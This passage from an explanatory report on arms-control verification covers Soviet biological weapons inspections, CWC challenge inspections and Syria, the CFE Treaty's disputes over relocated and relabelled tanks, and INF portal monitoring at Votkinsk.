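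Biopreparat looked like a pharmaceutical enterprise, and partly was one. Alibek, its former first deputy chief, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on his figures to put total employment in the Soviet programme at about 70,000. Some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, and roughly 15,000 worked at five military institutes. These are one insider's estimates, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives about 10,000 for the military laboratories. Several of the civilian plants were on standby to produce agents.

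The Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme more secret internally than its nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. Scientists in the programme had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the Americans were doing the same, but Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured its former laboratories in August 1972, while the US government was converting them to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew the American programme was over but did not necessarily pass this on. Opening the laboratories did not persuade the Soviet government to stop, as it had its own reasons to continue.

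### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After press reports appeared in 1980, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the analysts found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. This suggested a serious accident but could not show what the site was for.

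The meat story held up surprisingly well. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented it in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and 64 deaths. Several of the American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They did not get into Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

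In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, household interviews and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families. They removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. Including 11 survivors, they counted 77 cases.

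They mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. All but six of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes beside the compound, beginning on Monday 2 April. That day the wind blew along the strip from the north, which it did in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

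This is strong evidence that spores escaped from the compound into the air. It does not show whether work there violated the BWC, because officials at the compound said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the BWC permits. The evidence of purpose came from people who had worked in the Soviet programme. Zilinskas, who interviewed many of them, writes that the institute's main job was to mass-produce germs for weapons.

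### What the hosts kept from their visitors

The most important of these insiders was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat.

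The two sides then spent months negotiating access, recording, vaccinations and the length of the visits. The Soviet authorities used the time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, which the two governments had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

- At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, claiming that quarantine rules applied.
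- At Koltsovo technicians admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not explain why the institute had the virus.
- At Pasechnik's old institute the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were for grinding salt. Milling can also reduce a dried agent to particles small enough to inhale.

The visitors could make little use of documents, and the hosts disputed their right to take samples. But what they saw matched what the defector Pasechnik had described. Without his account, the sites would have looked to them like odd pharmaceutical laboratories.

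By then the Soviet side was demanding visits in return, and in December 1991 its team toured four American sites. The team saw derelict filling lines and half-dismantled chambers from before 1969 and claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kanatjan Alibekov, a member of the team who later wrote *Biohazard*, defected in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its own visitors in 1991.

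### The trilateral process

Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had violated the BWC. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would have to wait for further talks.

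In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute, with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on.

American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, with a day's or a weekend's notice. They were allowed only four sites, so each side had a reason to argue about what counted as one. Two of the plants, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russia insisted that each organisation's legal boundary marked the edge of a site, and would open the adjoining buildings only if the visitors gave up another site. At three of the four sites, the teams still saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers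 and space for weapons-filling lines.

None of this was conclusive, because every site could also have served a peaceful purpose. The three governments tried to negotiate rules for visiting the military laboratories but never finished. Draft rules from 1994 would have limited each visit to two days and required agreement on its aims beforehand. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their own past programmes, and the account Russia eventually gave in return fell well short of what they expected. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer. According to Zilinskas, the military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016, and officials under Vladimir Putin had gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

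The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account, and some equipment was dismantled afterwards. But they failed almost completely on coverage, the c in the sampling formula. Biopreparat was the outer part of the programme, and the visitors never reached the military part. Managed access did not help, because it gave a dishonest host polite reasons to refuse entry.

Reciprocity also caused problems. In February 1994 a Russian team visited two Pfizer plants in the United States. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and had agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visit probably revealed nothing of commercial value, but it alarmed the American drug industry for years. By contrast, Evans Medical, a smaller company in Liverpool, prepared with government advisers, gave the Russians most of what they asked for and showed that it had done nothing forbidden.

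### The protocol that failed in 2001

Between 1995 and 2001 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add some verification. Under the draft, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a small organisation would send teams to some of them, and any party could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. US criticism was well known, but few states had expected the country to reject the negotiating format as well as the text, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

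The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would hurt honest countries. A determined violator could leave a laboratory off its declaration or clean it before a visit. Inspectors would learn trade secrets from the American biotechnology industry and weaknesses in the American biodefence programme, both the largest in the world. The administration also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack Western export controls on biological equipment.

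Supporters replied that although nobody expected a visit to prove innocence, declarations and visits would require a violator to keep more lies consistent and would give other governments grounds for asking questions. The BWC on its own did neither. The draft let hosts shield sensitive equipment, and chemical companies were already subject to international inspections. Some supporters added that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits that their government now called too weak.

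The experience in Russia supports both sides. Teams with excellent intelligence had walked through weapons laboratories without finding conclusive proof, so the Americans were right to doubt that less well-informed inspectors would do better on a routine visit. But the same teams had learned a good deal, and Evans Medical had shown that a company could protect its trade secrets. The objection about trade secrets therefore looks weaker on the evidence, though it mattered politically. War on the Rocks attributes the failure of the talks to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and to the physical difficulty of telling one fermenter from another.

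Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the treaty's three depositaries, can each veto action. In 2022, Russia used the article to allege that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, which only China and Russia supported.

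### The talks in 2026

The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a consensus-based working group to strengthen the convention. By the close of its ninth session on 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). No government is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026.

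The draft would create an advisory body on science and another to promote cooperation in peaceful biology. On verification, it mostly sets out what later discussions might cover, so the BWC would still have no inspectors even if states agreed to the draft. Iran and Russia have been the main objectors in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode without agreement.

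### Why chemistry got inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Like the BWC, it defines weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities consistent with that use. The CWC nevertheless has inspectors, so the BWC's wording cannot be why it lacks them.

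Vaynman and Volpe's two properties do not fully explain the difference either. They rate both technologies as having military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and as being integrated only a little into the military but heavily into the civilian economy. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemistry in a zone where intrusive inspection is possible.

Quantity may help explain why only the chemical ban has inspectors. An army needs chemical agents by the tonne, and making and storing a tonne of sarin takes a plant, precursors and bunkers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, comparing chemical weapons with AI, observe that sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is close to proof of a weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union also had declared stockpiles to destroy, which gave inspectors a large, clearly defined task. The American chemical industry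 helped design the chemical inspections, while the drug industry opposed inspections for biological weapons.

Under the CWC, each government declares its weapons, its former weapons plants and the civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. The chemicals are divided into three schedules according to their danger and civilian usefulness. Sarin is in Schedule 1, and thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink, is in Schedule 2. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check the declarations, with 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. Its inspectors also watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

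### Challenge inspection on paper

Under the CWC, OPCW teams can carry out challenge inspections of undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote of its members, so a suspected state and its allies cannot normally block an inspection.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Executive Council votes to stop the request, if it does | 12 hours after receiving it |
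| Host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| Host begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| Host brings the team to the site's perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Host lets the team inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| Team finishes | 84 hours after the inspection begins, unless both sides extend it |

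Much of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter. If the host thinks the requested perimeter encloses too much, it can propose another, and the two sides have up to 72 hours at the site to agree. If they fail, the host's perimeter becomes final, though the host must still give some access inside the requested one.

Inside the site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of opening all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

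A host could therefore have about five days between learning the location of the inspection site and letting inspectors in. That is long enough to drive away shells or documents, unless the checks at the exits catch them. Cleaning a production plant is harder, because nerve agents and mustard gas leave breakdown products in concrete, soil and pipework.

### Why nobody has asked for one

No party has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have often accused one another of violations. For years, the United States has formally judged that Russia and Iran are violating the CWC. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of making the agent. It invited the OPCW to test samples in England but did not ask for an inspection in Russia.

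A state that requests an inspection has a lot to lose. Its request names a place, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities to the host. If inspectors find nothing, whether because the intelligence was wrong or because the host used its five days to hide the evidence, the host can present the result as proof of innocence. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. The great-power patrons that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame can seldom block a request in the Executive Council, so they presumably protect the host from the consequences instead.

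Governments also have gentler options than a challenge inspection, such as asking for clarification or inviting inspectors onto their own territory. The fact that no government has requested a challenge inspection has probably made them all more reluctant to do so, because the first request would now look like a grave diplomatic escalation, whatever the treaty intended. The OPCW trains for these inspections, but it has only about 100 inspectors and would have to take some off other work to inspect a large site.

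### Syria's declarations

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, which other countries removed and destroyed while Syria's civil war continued.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine it, and Syria amended it at least 17 times as questions came up. Inspectors found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, in samples from a military research site where Syria had declared neither. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after 2013.

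Sampling and careful comparison of documents had shown the inspectors that Syria's declaration was false, but they could not find out what was missing without Syria's help. No government requested a challenge inspection. Russia protected Syria diplomatically, and the OPCW's special missions already gave governments a way to investigate, although Syria could delay the missions and refuse visas to their members.

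Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025, including some that Assad's government had never declared. The teams took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. That year the OPCW said that more than 100 locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

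Those 100 sites are only suspected, and many may turn out to be empty or trivial. But if only a quarter of them are real, inspectors who kept to declared sites could have visited only about half of the relevant places. The rest became accessible only after a change of government, and by then looting and Israeli air strikes threatened to destroy some of the evidence.

### The American exemption

A host can also narrow access by passing a law. When the US Senate approved the CWC in April 1997, it attached 28 conditions, one of which barred sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Congress put the same rule into the implementing act of 1998. The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security.

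The rationale was partly constitutional. Most of the sites are private property, and the Fourth Amendment protects their owners from unreasonable searches, so the act sets up a procedure for obtaining warrants. The CWC allows a host to take such constitutional duties into account. Supporters of the sampling rule feared that a foreign laboratory could work out a company's secret process from a few millilitres of product. They also noted that some US laboratories meet the OPCW's standards.

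Critics answered that the CWC already protects secrets through managed access and gives no government the right to refuse an inspection. The president can refuse routine inspections as well as challenge inspections, based solely on the president's own judgement. Keeping samples in the United States also undermines the purpose of using independent laboratories, which is to avoid having the host test itself. American officials would be unlikely to accept an Iranian law that did the same. Under treaty law, the statute does not excuse a violation, but no court is likely to order a president to let inspectors into a base.

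No president has had to use the power to block a challenge inspection, because no country has requested one. Critics worried more that other governments could copy the American wording and cite the American example to keep inspectors out of a particular building or keep samples inside their borders.

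## Conventional forces in Europe: moving and relabelling tanks

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, defines a weapon mostly by physical features, whereas the biological and chemical conventions define one by its purpose. A battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres on a turret that turns full circle. Governments therefore argued about where a tank was and which part of the armed forces owned it, and seldom about whether it was a tank.

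The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. Each bloc could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles (such as troop carriers), 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. According to a Canadian military adviser quoted in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), negotiators left out artillery smaller than 100 millimetres because inspectors could not search everywhere for it.

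The ceilings covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The treaty also drew nested zones around the old East-West frontier, each with a lower ceiling, so that neither bloc could mass its whole allowance at the border for a surprise attack. Separate limits covered the northern and southern flanks. No country could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total, which in practice restrained only the Soviet Union.

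A country above its limits had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to eliminate the excess, usually by cutting up, blowing up or converting the equipment. It could not move the excess out of the area instead. But these rules did not apply to equipment that had left the area before the treaty was signed.

### Inspections that depended on declarations

Each government declared its equipment down to the level of the regiment or brigade, with locations and chains of command. Every such unit that held equipment limited by the treaty counted as an "object of verification", as did storage and repair sites. A country had to accept a number of routine inspections equal to 20% of its objects in the first 120 days, 10% a year while it made its cuts, and eventually 15% a year.

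NATO wanted to base inspection quotas on a country's area and its amount of equipment. The Warsaw Pact preferred to count units and sites, and the final rule was closer to its proposal. As a result, a host that declared fewer objects received fewer inspections.

Inspectors could also request challenge inspections elsewhere, at first for up to 15% of the routine quota. The host could refuse if it gave a reasonable assurance that the site held no equipment limited by the treaty. Nobody monitored the factories. The United States had initially favoured permanent monitors at factory gates, but its allies feared exposing their industrial secrets.

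### Moving equipment beyond the Urals

By its own count, the Soviet Union moved some 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals between about January 1989 and the treaty's signing. Richard Kerr, the CIA's acting director, compared the move to the Oklahoma land rush.

| Soviet ground equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the treaty area, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 |
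| Moved east of the Urals before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 |
| Counted by Moscow as limited at signature | 20,725 | 29,890 | 13,938 |
| In naval units that Moscow did not count | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Soviet ceiling | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 |

If this equipment had stayed in Europe, Moscow would have had to destroy most of it. American officials had predicted that the treaty would eliminate about 100,000 Soviet items. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) put the number the Soviets eventually had to eliminate at about 23,000.

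The relocation did not violate any clause of the treaty. Even the general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force begins only at signature. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the stockpiling was "not illegal under the treaty" but created a potential threat just outside the area it covered (Hansard, 1991).

The Soviet Union had several reasons to move its tanks besides avoiding their destruction. Mikhail Gorbachev had promised unilateral withdrawals in December 1988, and Eastern European governments wanted Soviet troops to leave. Soviet officials also said that they had too little storage space and too few destruction plants west of the Urals. The United States also moved tanks out of Europe, on a smaller scale. Koulik and Kokoski note that it transferred about 14% of its tank holdings to Egypt and other countries, which spared it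 from having to destroy them.

Moving the equipment beyond the Urals greatly reduced the number of Soviet weapons destroyed under the treaty, but it still served part of the treaty's purpose by making a surprise attack harder. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought Soviet forces would need months to mobilise and train with the equipment stored there.

The moves and the accompanying reorganisation shortened the list of places to inspect. NATO expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects of verification, but Moscow declared 895 and later corrected the figure to 910. By Koulik and Kokoski's account, 360 of the missing objects were chemical, communications and control units that no longer held equipment limited by the treaty. Withdrawals from Eastern Europe accounted for about 200 more. The Soviet army had also merged some under-strength regiments and turned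 some weak divisions into storage sites, each of which could count as a single object.

The number of routine inspections of Soviet forces in the first round therefore fell from about 320 to 182. Some of this loss was harmless, because a unit without tanks has none to count. Merging sites caused more trouble, because inspectors had only 48 hours to cover a base that might now be much larger.

Even so, 182 visits were more than enough to detect large-scale lies about declared sites. If a fifth of the sites had false declarations, 11 random visits would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one, according to the sampling formula. But inspectors had no right to visit any site east of the Urals.

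### Army divisions in the navy

The Soviet declaration caused a second dispute. General Bronislav Omelichev of the Soviet General Staff said that the country had begun strengthening its coastal defences in 1987 and had since transferred three army divisions to the navy. These were motor-rifle divisions, which combine infantry with tanks and artillery. The Soviet Union listed their equipment when it signed the treaty but did not count it against the ceilings.

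The Soviet Union also left out more than 6,000 items held by the naval infantry, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence and several other organisations. In February 1991 it agreed to count some of them, which left 5,457 in dispute. The naval infantry and coastal defence forces held 3,738 of these, and nearly all the rest were troop carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated land-based nuclear missiles.

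These numbers are small compared with the 57,300 items already moved, but even a modest exclusion could remove much of a country's required cut, which was the difference between its holdings and its ceiling. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 763 pieces of artillery if the naval guns were excluded and 1,843 if they were counted.

The transfer also affected inspections. Had the three divisions stayed in the army, each of their regiments would have been an object of verification, open to routine inspection. Negotiators had already agreed to exempt naval infantry from these inspections, and the Soviet Union held that the new coastal defence divisions were outside the treaty altogether.

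### The argument over Article III

The Soviet government based its legal case on the negotiating mandate, which covered ground, air and air-defence forces. Omelichev argued that naval forces had never been a subject of the talks. On this view, the counting rule in Article III applied only to the forces under negotiation, so it no longer covered a division once that division came under naval command.

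The negotiators' earlier treatment of the navy gave the case some support. They had dealt with land-based naval aircraft in a separate political declaration and exempted naval infantry from routine inspection, so a reader could conclude that naval forces were a separate matter.

The wording of Article III is against it, however. "All" battle tanks and other equipment in the five categories count if they are in the treaty area, with seven exceptions: equipment that is being manufactured, used for research, kept in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, held by internal security forces (for some types only) or in transit. None of these exceptions mentions the navy. As the American legal commentary *Article III* points out, the rule is not restricted to equipment in what a government chooses to call its conventional armed forces.

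The exception for internal security forces also shows that the drafters exempted organisations explicitly when they meant to. The declaration on naval aircraft weakens the Soviet case too, because it would have been largely unnecessary if everything under naval command were already exempt. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, including Moscow's Warsaw Pact allies.

A government could also reduce its obligations by using one of the listed exceptions. When the parties revised their data in February 1991, Czechoslovakia reported about 5,000 items as awaiting export. The number of its tanks subject to the treaty's limits fell from 3,035 to 1,797. Since its ceiling was 1,435, it had to eliminate 362 tanks instead of 1,600. Other countries questioned whether exports on that scale were consistent with its "normal practices", as Article III required.

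### The settlement of June 1991

At a conference of the signatories in Vienna on 14 June 1991, Moscow issued the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The other 21 governments accepted it in matching statements, and all of the statements were legally binding. Its main terms were these:

- The Soviet Union would make further cuts equal to the 3,738 items in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces, and would fit those forces within its overall ceilings.
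- It could withdraw about half of the tanks and guns concerned beyond the Urals, but only if it destroyed or converted an equal number there.
- The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 troop carriers outside the ceilings, as internal security equipment.
- In future, all land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment", unless one of the agreed documents said otherwise.

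The Soviet Union was to destroy half of 933 tanks. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, when American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5, the Soviet negotiators replied that destroying half a tank was "absurd" and agreed to destroy 467. The terms for 753 armoured troop carriers were more lenient. The Soviet Union could remove the seats from one side of each vehicle and weld in ammunition racks, after which the vehicle no longer counted.

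Neither side had to abandon its reading of Article III. The drafters referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty limited that equipment. American senators complained that Moscow had never repudiated its interpretation. The Senate consented to the treaty in November on the condition that the United States would treat a breach of the Soviet statement as equivalent to a breach of the treaty.

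The settlement returned the equipment to the treaty count but restored only part of the inspectors' access. Naval infantry and coastal defence units became subject to challenge inspections, which Moscow could refuse, rather than routine ones. The quota of 182 routine inspections allowed only about 27 challenge inspections of all Soviet forces in the first 120 days. But Soviet negotiators conceded that systematic refusals would violate their promise of effective verification.

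Moscow made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 guns east of the Urals. Other countries could check this only by satellite. Russia took over the pledge and carried it out late, but NATO governments eventually confirmed that it had destroyed the tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

### How the other parties found out, and what they could do

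The governments had exchanged their data in Vienna the day before signing. Western analysts compared the Soviet figures with intelligence estimates and with Moscow's earlier figures for July 1988. American officials first reported a gap of 20,000 to 40,000 items. They had trouble working out when equipment on the move had left the treaty area, and later revised the gap sharply downwards. By mid-1991 they had reasonably good evidence of only about 800 undeclared pieces of ground equipment, though several thousand more may have crossed the Urals after the signing.

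The naval divisions were easier to identify because the declarations had to show which command each unit belonged to, which a satellite photograph of a tank does not reveal. Moscow openly acknowledged the transfer, so Koulik and Kokoski treat it as a matter of resolving a disagreement rather than detecting a violation.

The other parties had leverage because the treaty was not yet in force, and they agreed not to put it into effect until Moscow settled the dispute. In Czechoslovakia, for example, parliament approved the treaty but President Václav Havel withheld his signature. The Soviet General Staff resisted a compromise. In May 1991 Gorbachev sent its chief, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The US and Soviet foreign ministers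 reached a deal on 1 June.

This leverage would have been much weaker a few years later. The treaty's Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, so a government accused of a violation could block a ruling against it. The Reagan administration had announced its new reading of the ABM Treaty 13 years after that treaty took effect, when the Soviet Union could no longer withhold ratification.

Disputes over wording continued once inspections began in 1992. *Declared Site Access* describes how an American team leader, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz, objected that the Russian officers' new interpretation of "declared site" gave inspectors less access than the treaty required. He could not overrule his hosts, but he could record the disagreement in his report as an "ambiguity".

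### The flanks, suspension and withdrawal

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to share the Soviet allowance on the flanks with Ukraine, Moldova and the states of the South Caucasus. It then fought a war in Chechnya, inside the flank zone, and said in November 1995 that it could not meet the limits there. The parties settled the dispute in May 1996 by openly agreeing to loosen the limits. They redrew the zone to cover less Russian territory and gave Russia more time to comply. The Jamestown Foundation reported that all the signatories were satisfied, including neighbours such as Turkey and Norway that had been worried about a Russian build-up.

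In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In 2007 Russia called an emergency conference and threatened to stop observing the original treaty (World Politics Review, *Extraordinary Conference Fails to Achieve Agreement on CFE Treaty Dispute*). That December it suspended participation and stopped providing data or accepting inspections. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. *A Farewell to Arms . . . Control* (Rumer, 2018) describes the suspension as an effective withdrawal.

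NATO members kept meeting their treaty obligations to Russia for almost four years. In late 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia their data and accepting its inspectors, but they continued to exchange data and inspections with the other parties. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. The same day, the NATO members in the treaty announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary. Suspension would free them from the treaty's ceilings while allowing them to return to it later.

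## Missile limits that outlasted their inspections: the INF Treaty and New START

Unlike the later CFE Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union station monitors at each other's factory gates. The two countries signed it in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

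The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspections ran only for the three years of destruction and the ten years after that, ending in May 2001. The ban stayed in force for another 18 years.

### Thirteen years at a factory gate

A plant in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, used to assemble the SS-20, the most important of the banned missiles. In 1988 it was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars, so the Americans worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant disguised as an SS-25.

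| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 metres | 3.07 metres |
| Warheads | 3 | 1 |

The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans reached the Soviet plant at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. They could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history.

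Any railcar big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 had to stop on its way out. The inspectors weighed and measured it, and from 1990 they could also pull it through CargoScan, an X-ray system that showed the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could pick a missile at random and have its canister opened so they could look inside.

On the day the Americans arrived at Votkinsk, 21 Soviet inspectors began the same work at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the plant. The plant no longer made anything that resembled a banned missile, and the United States had offered it for inspection for reciprocity's sake.

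The eight openings a year would have been a modest check by themselves. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, the chance of opening at least one of those in a year would have been about 57%. The openings were useful as a backup to measurements that covered every large railcar. To cheat at Votkinsk, the Soviet Union would have had to get an SS-20 past the scales and the X-ray machine, and also be lucky enough that inspectors didn't open its canister.

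Inspectors also had to tell SS-20s from SS-25s at missile bases, because the Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to the SS-25. They did this by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. An American team took benchmark readings from both missiles in the summer of 1989. On later visits, inspectors set up a detector outside each canister, and the host had to open any canister whose reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could then choose one canister at random and have it opened, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. These visits came at short notice and were limited to ten inspectors and 24 hours on site. Each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years.

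The host could still obstruct inspections. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to aspects of CargoScan, including the storage of its magnetic tapes and the safety of its X-rays. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to move it into the scanner. The car sat under constant watch in a building in the American compound until the evening of 9 March, when the plant's officials said they were taking it away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left that day unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker complained to Eduard Shevardnadze, experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk, and by the end of the month the scanner was working, as FAS recounts.

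The dispute ended quickly because the inspectors had a second way of checking the missile and both governments wanted the treaty to succeed. The arrangement also revealed few of the host's secrets, since inspectors could establish whether an object was an SS-20 without seeing the production lines. It therefore largely avoided the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

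Its weakness was coverage. Inspectors could visit only sites that the treaty designated, and they could monitor only one plant.

### A cruise missile tested in two halves

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a forbidden range, after raising the matter privately the year before. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia had begun secretly developing the missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s and had finished a full programme of flight tests by 2015.

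The alleged method relied on an exception in the treaty. Missiles for ships and aircraft were legal, so either side could test them on land at any range, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. Coats said that Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test would look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly to a forbidden range from a truck.

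Russia denied any violation and at first did not acknowledge that the missile existed. After Washington published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia conceded that the 9M729 existed but said it could not reach the forbidden range. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander-M system and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Coats complained that Russia never answered questions about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher.

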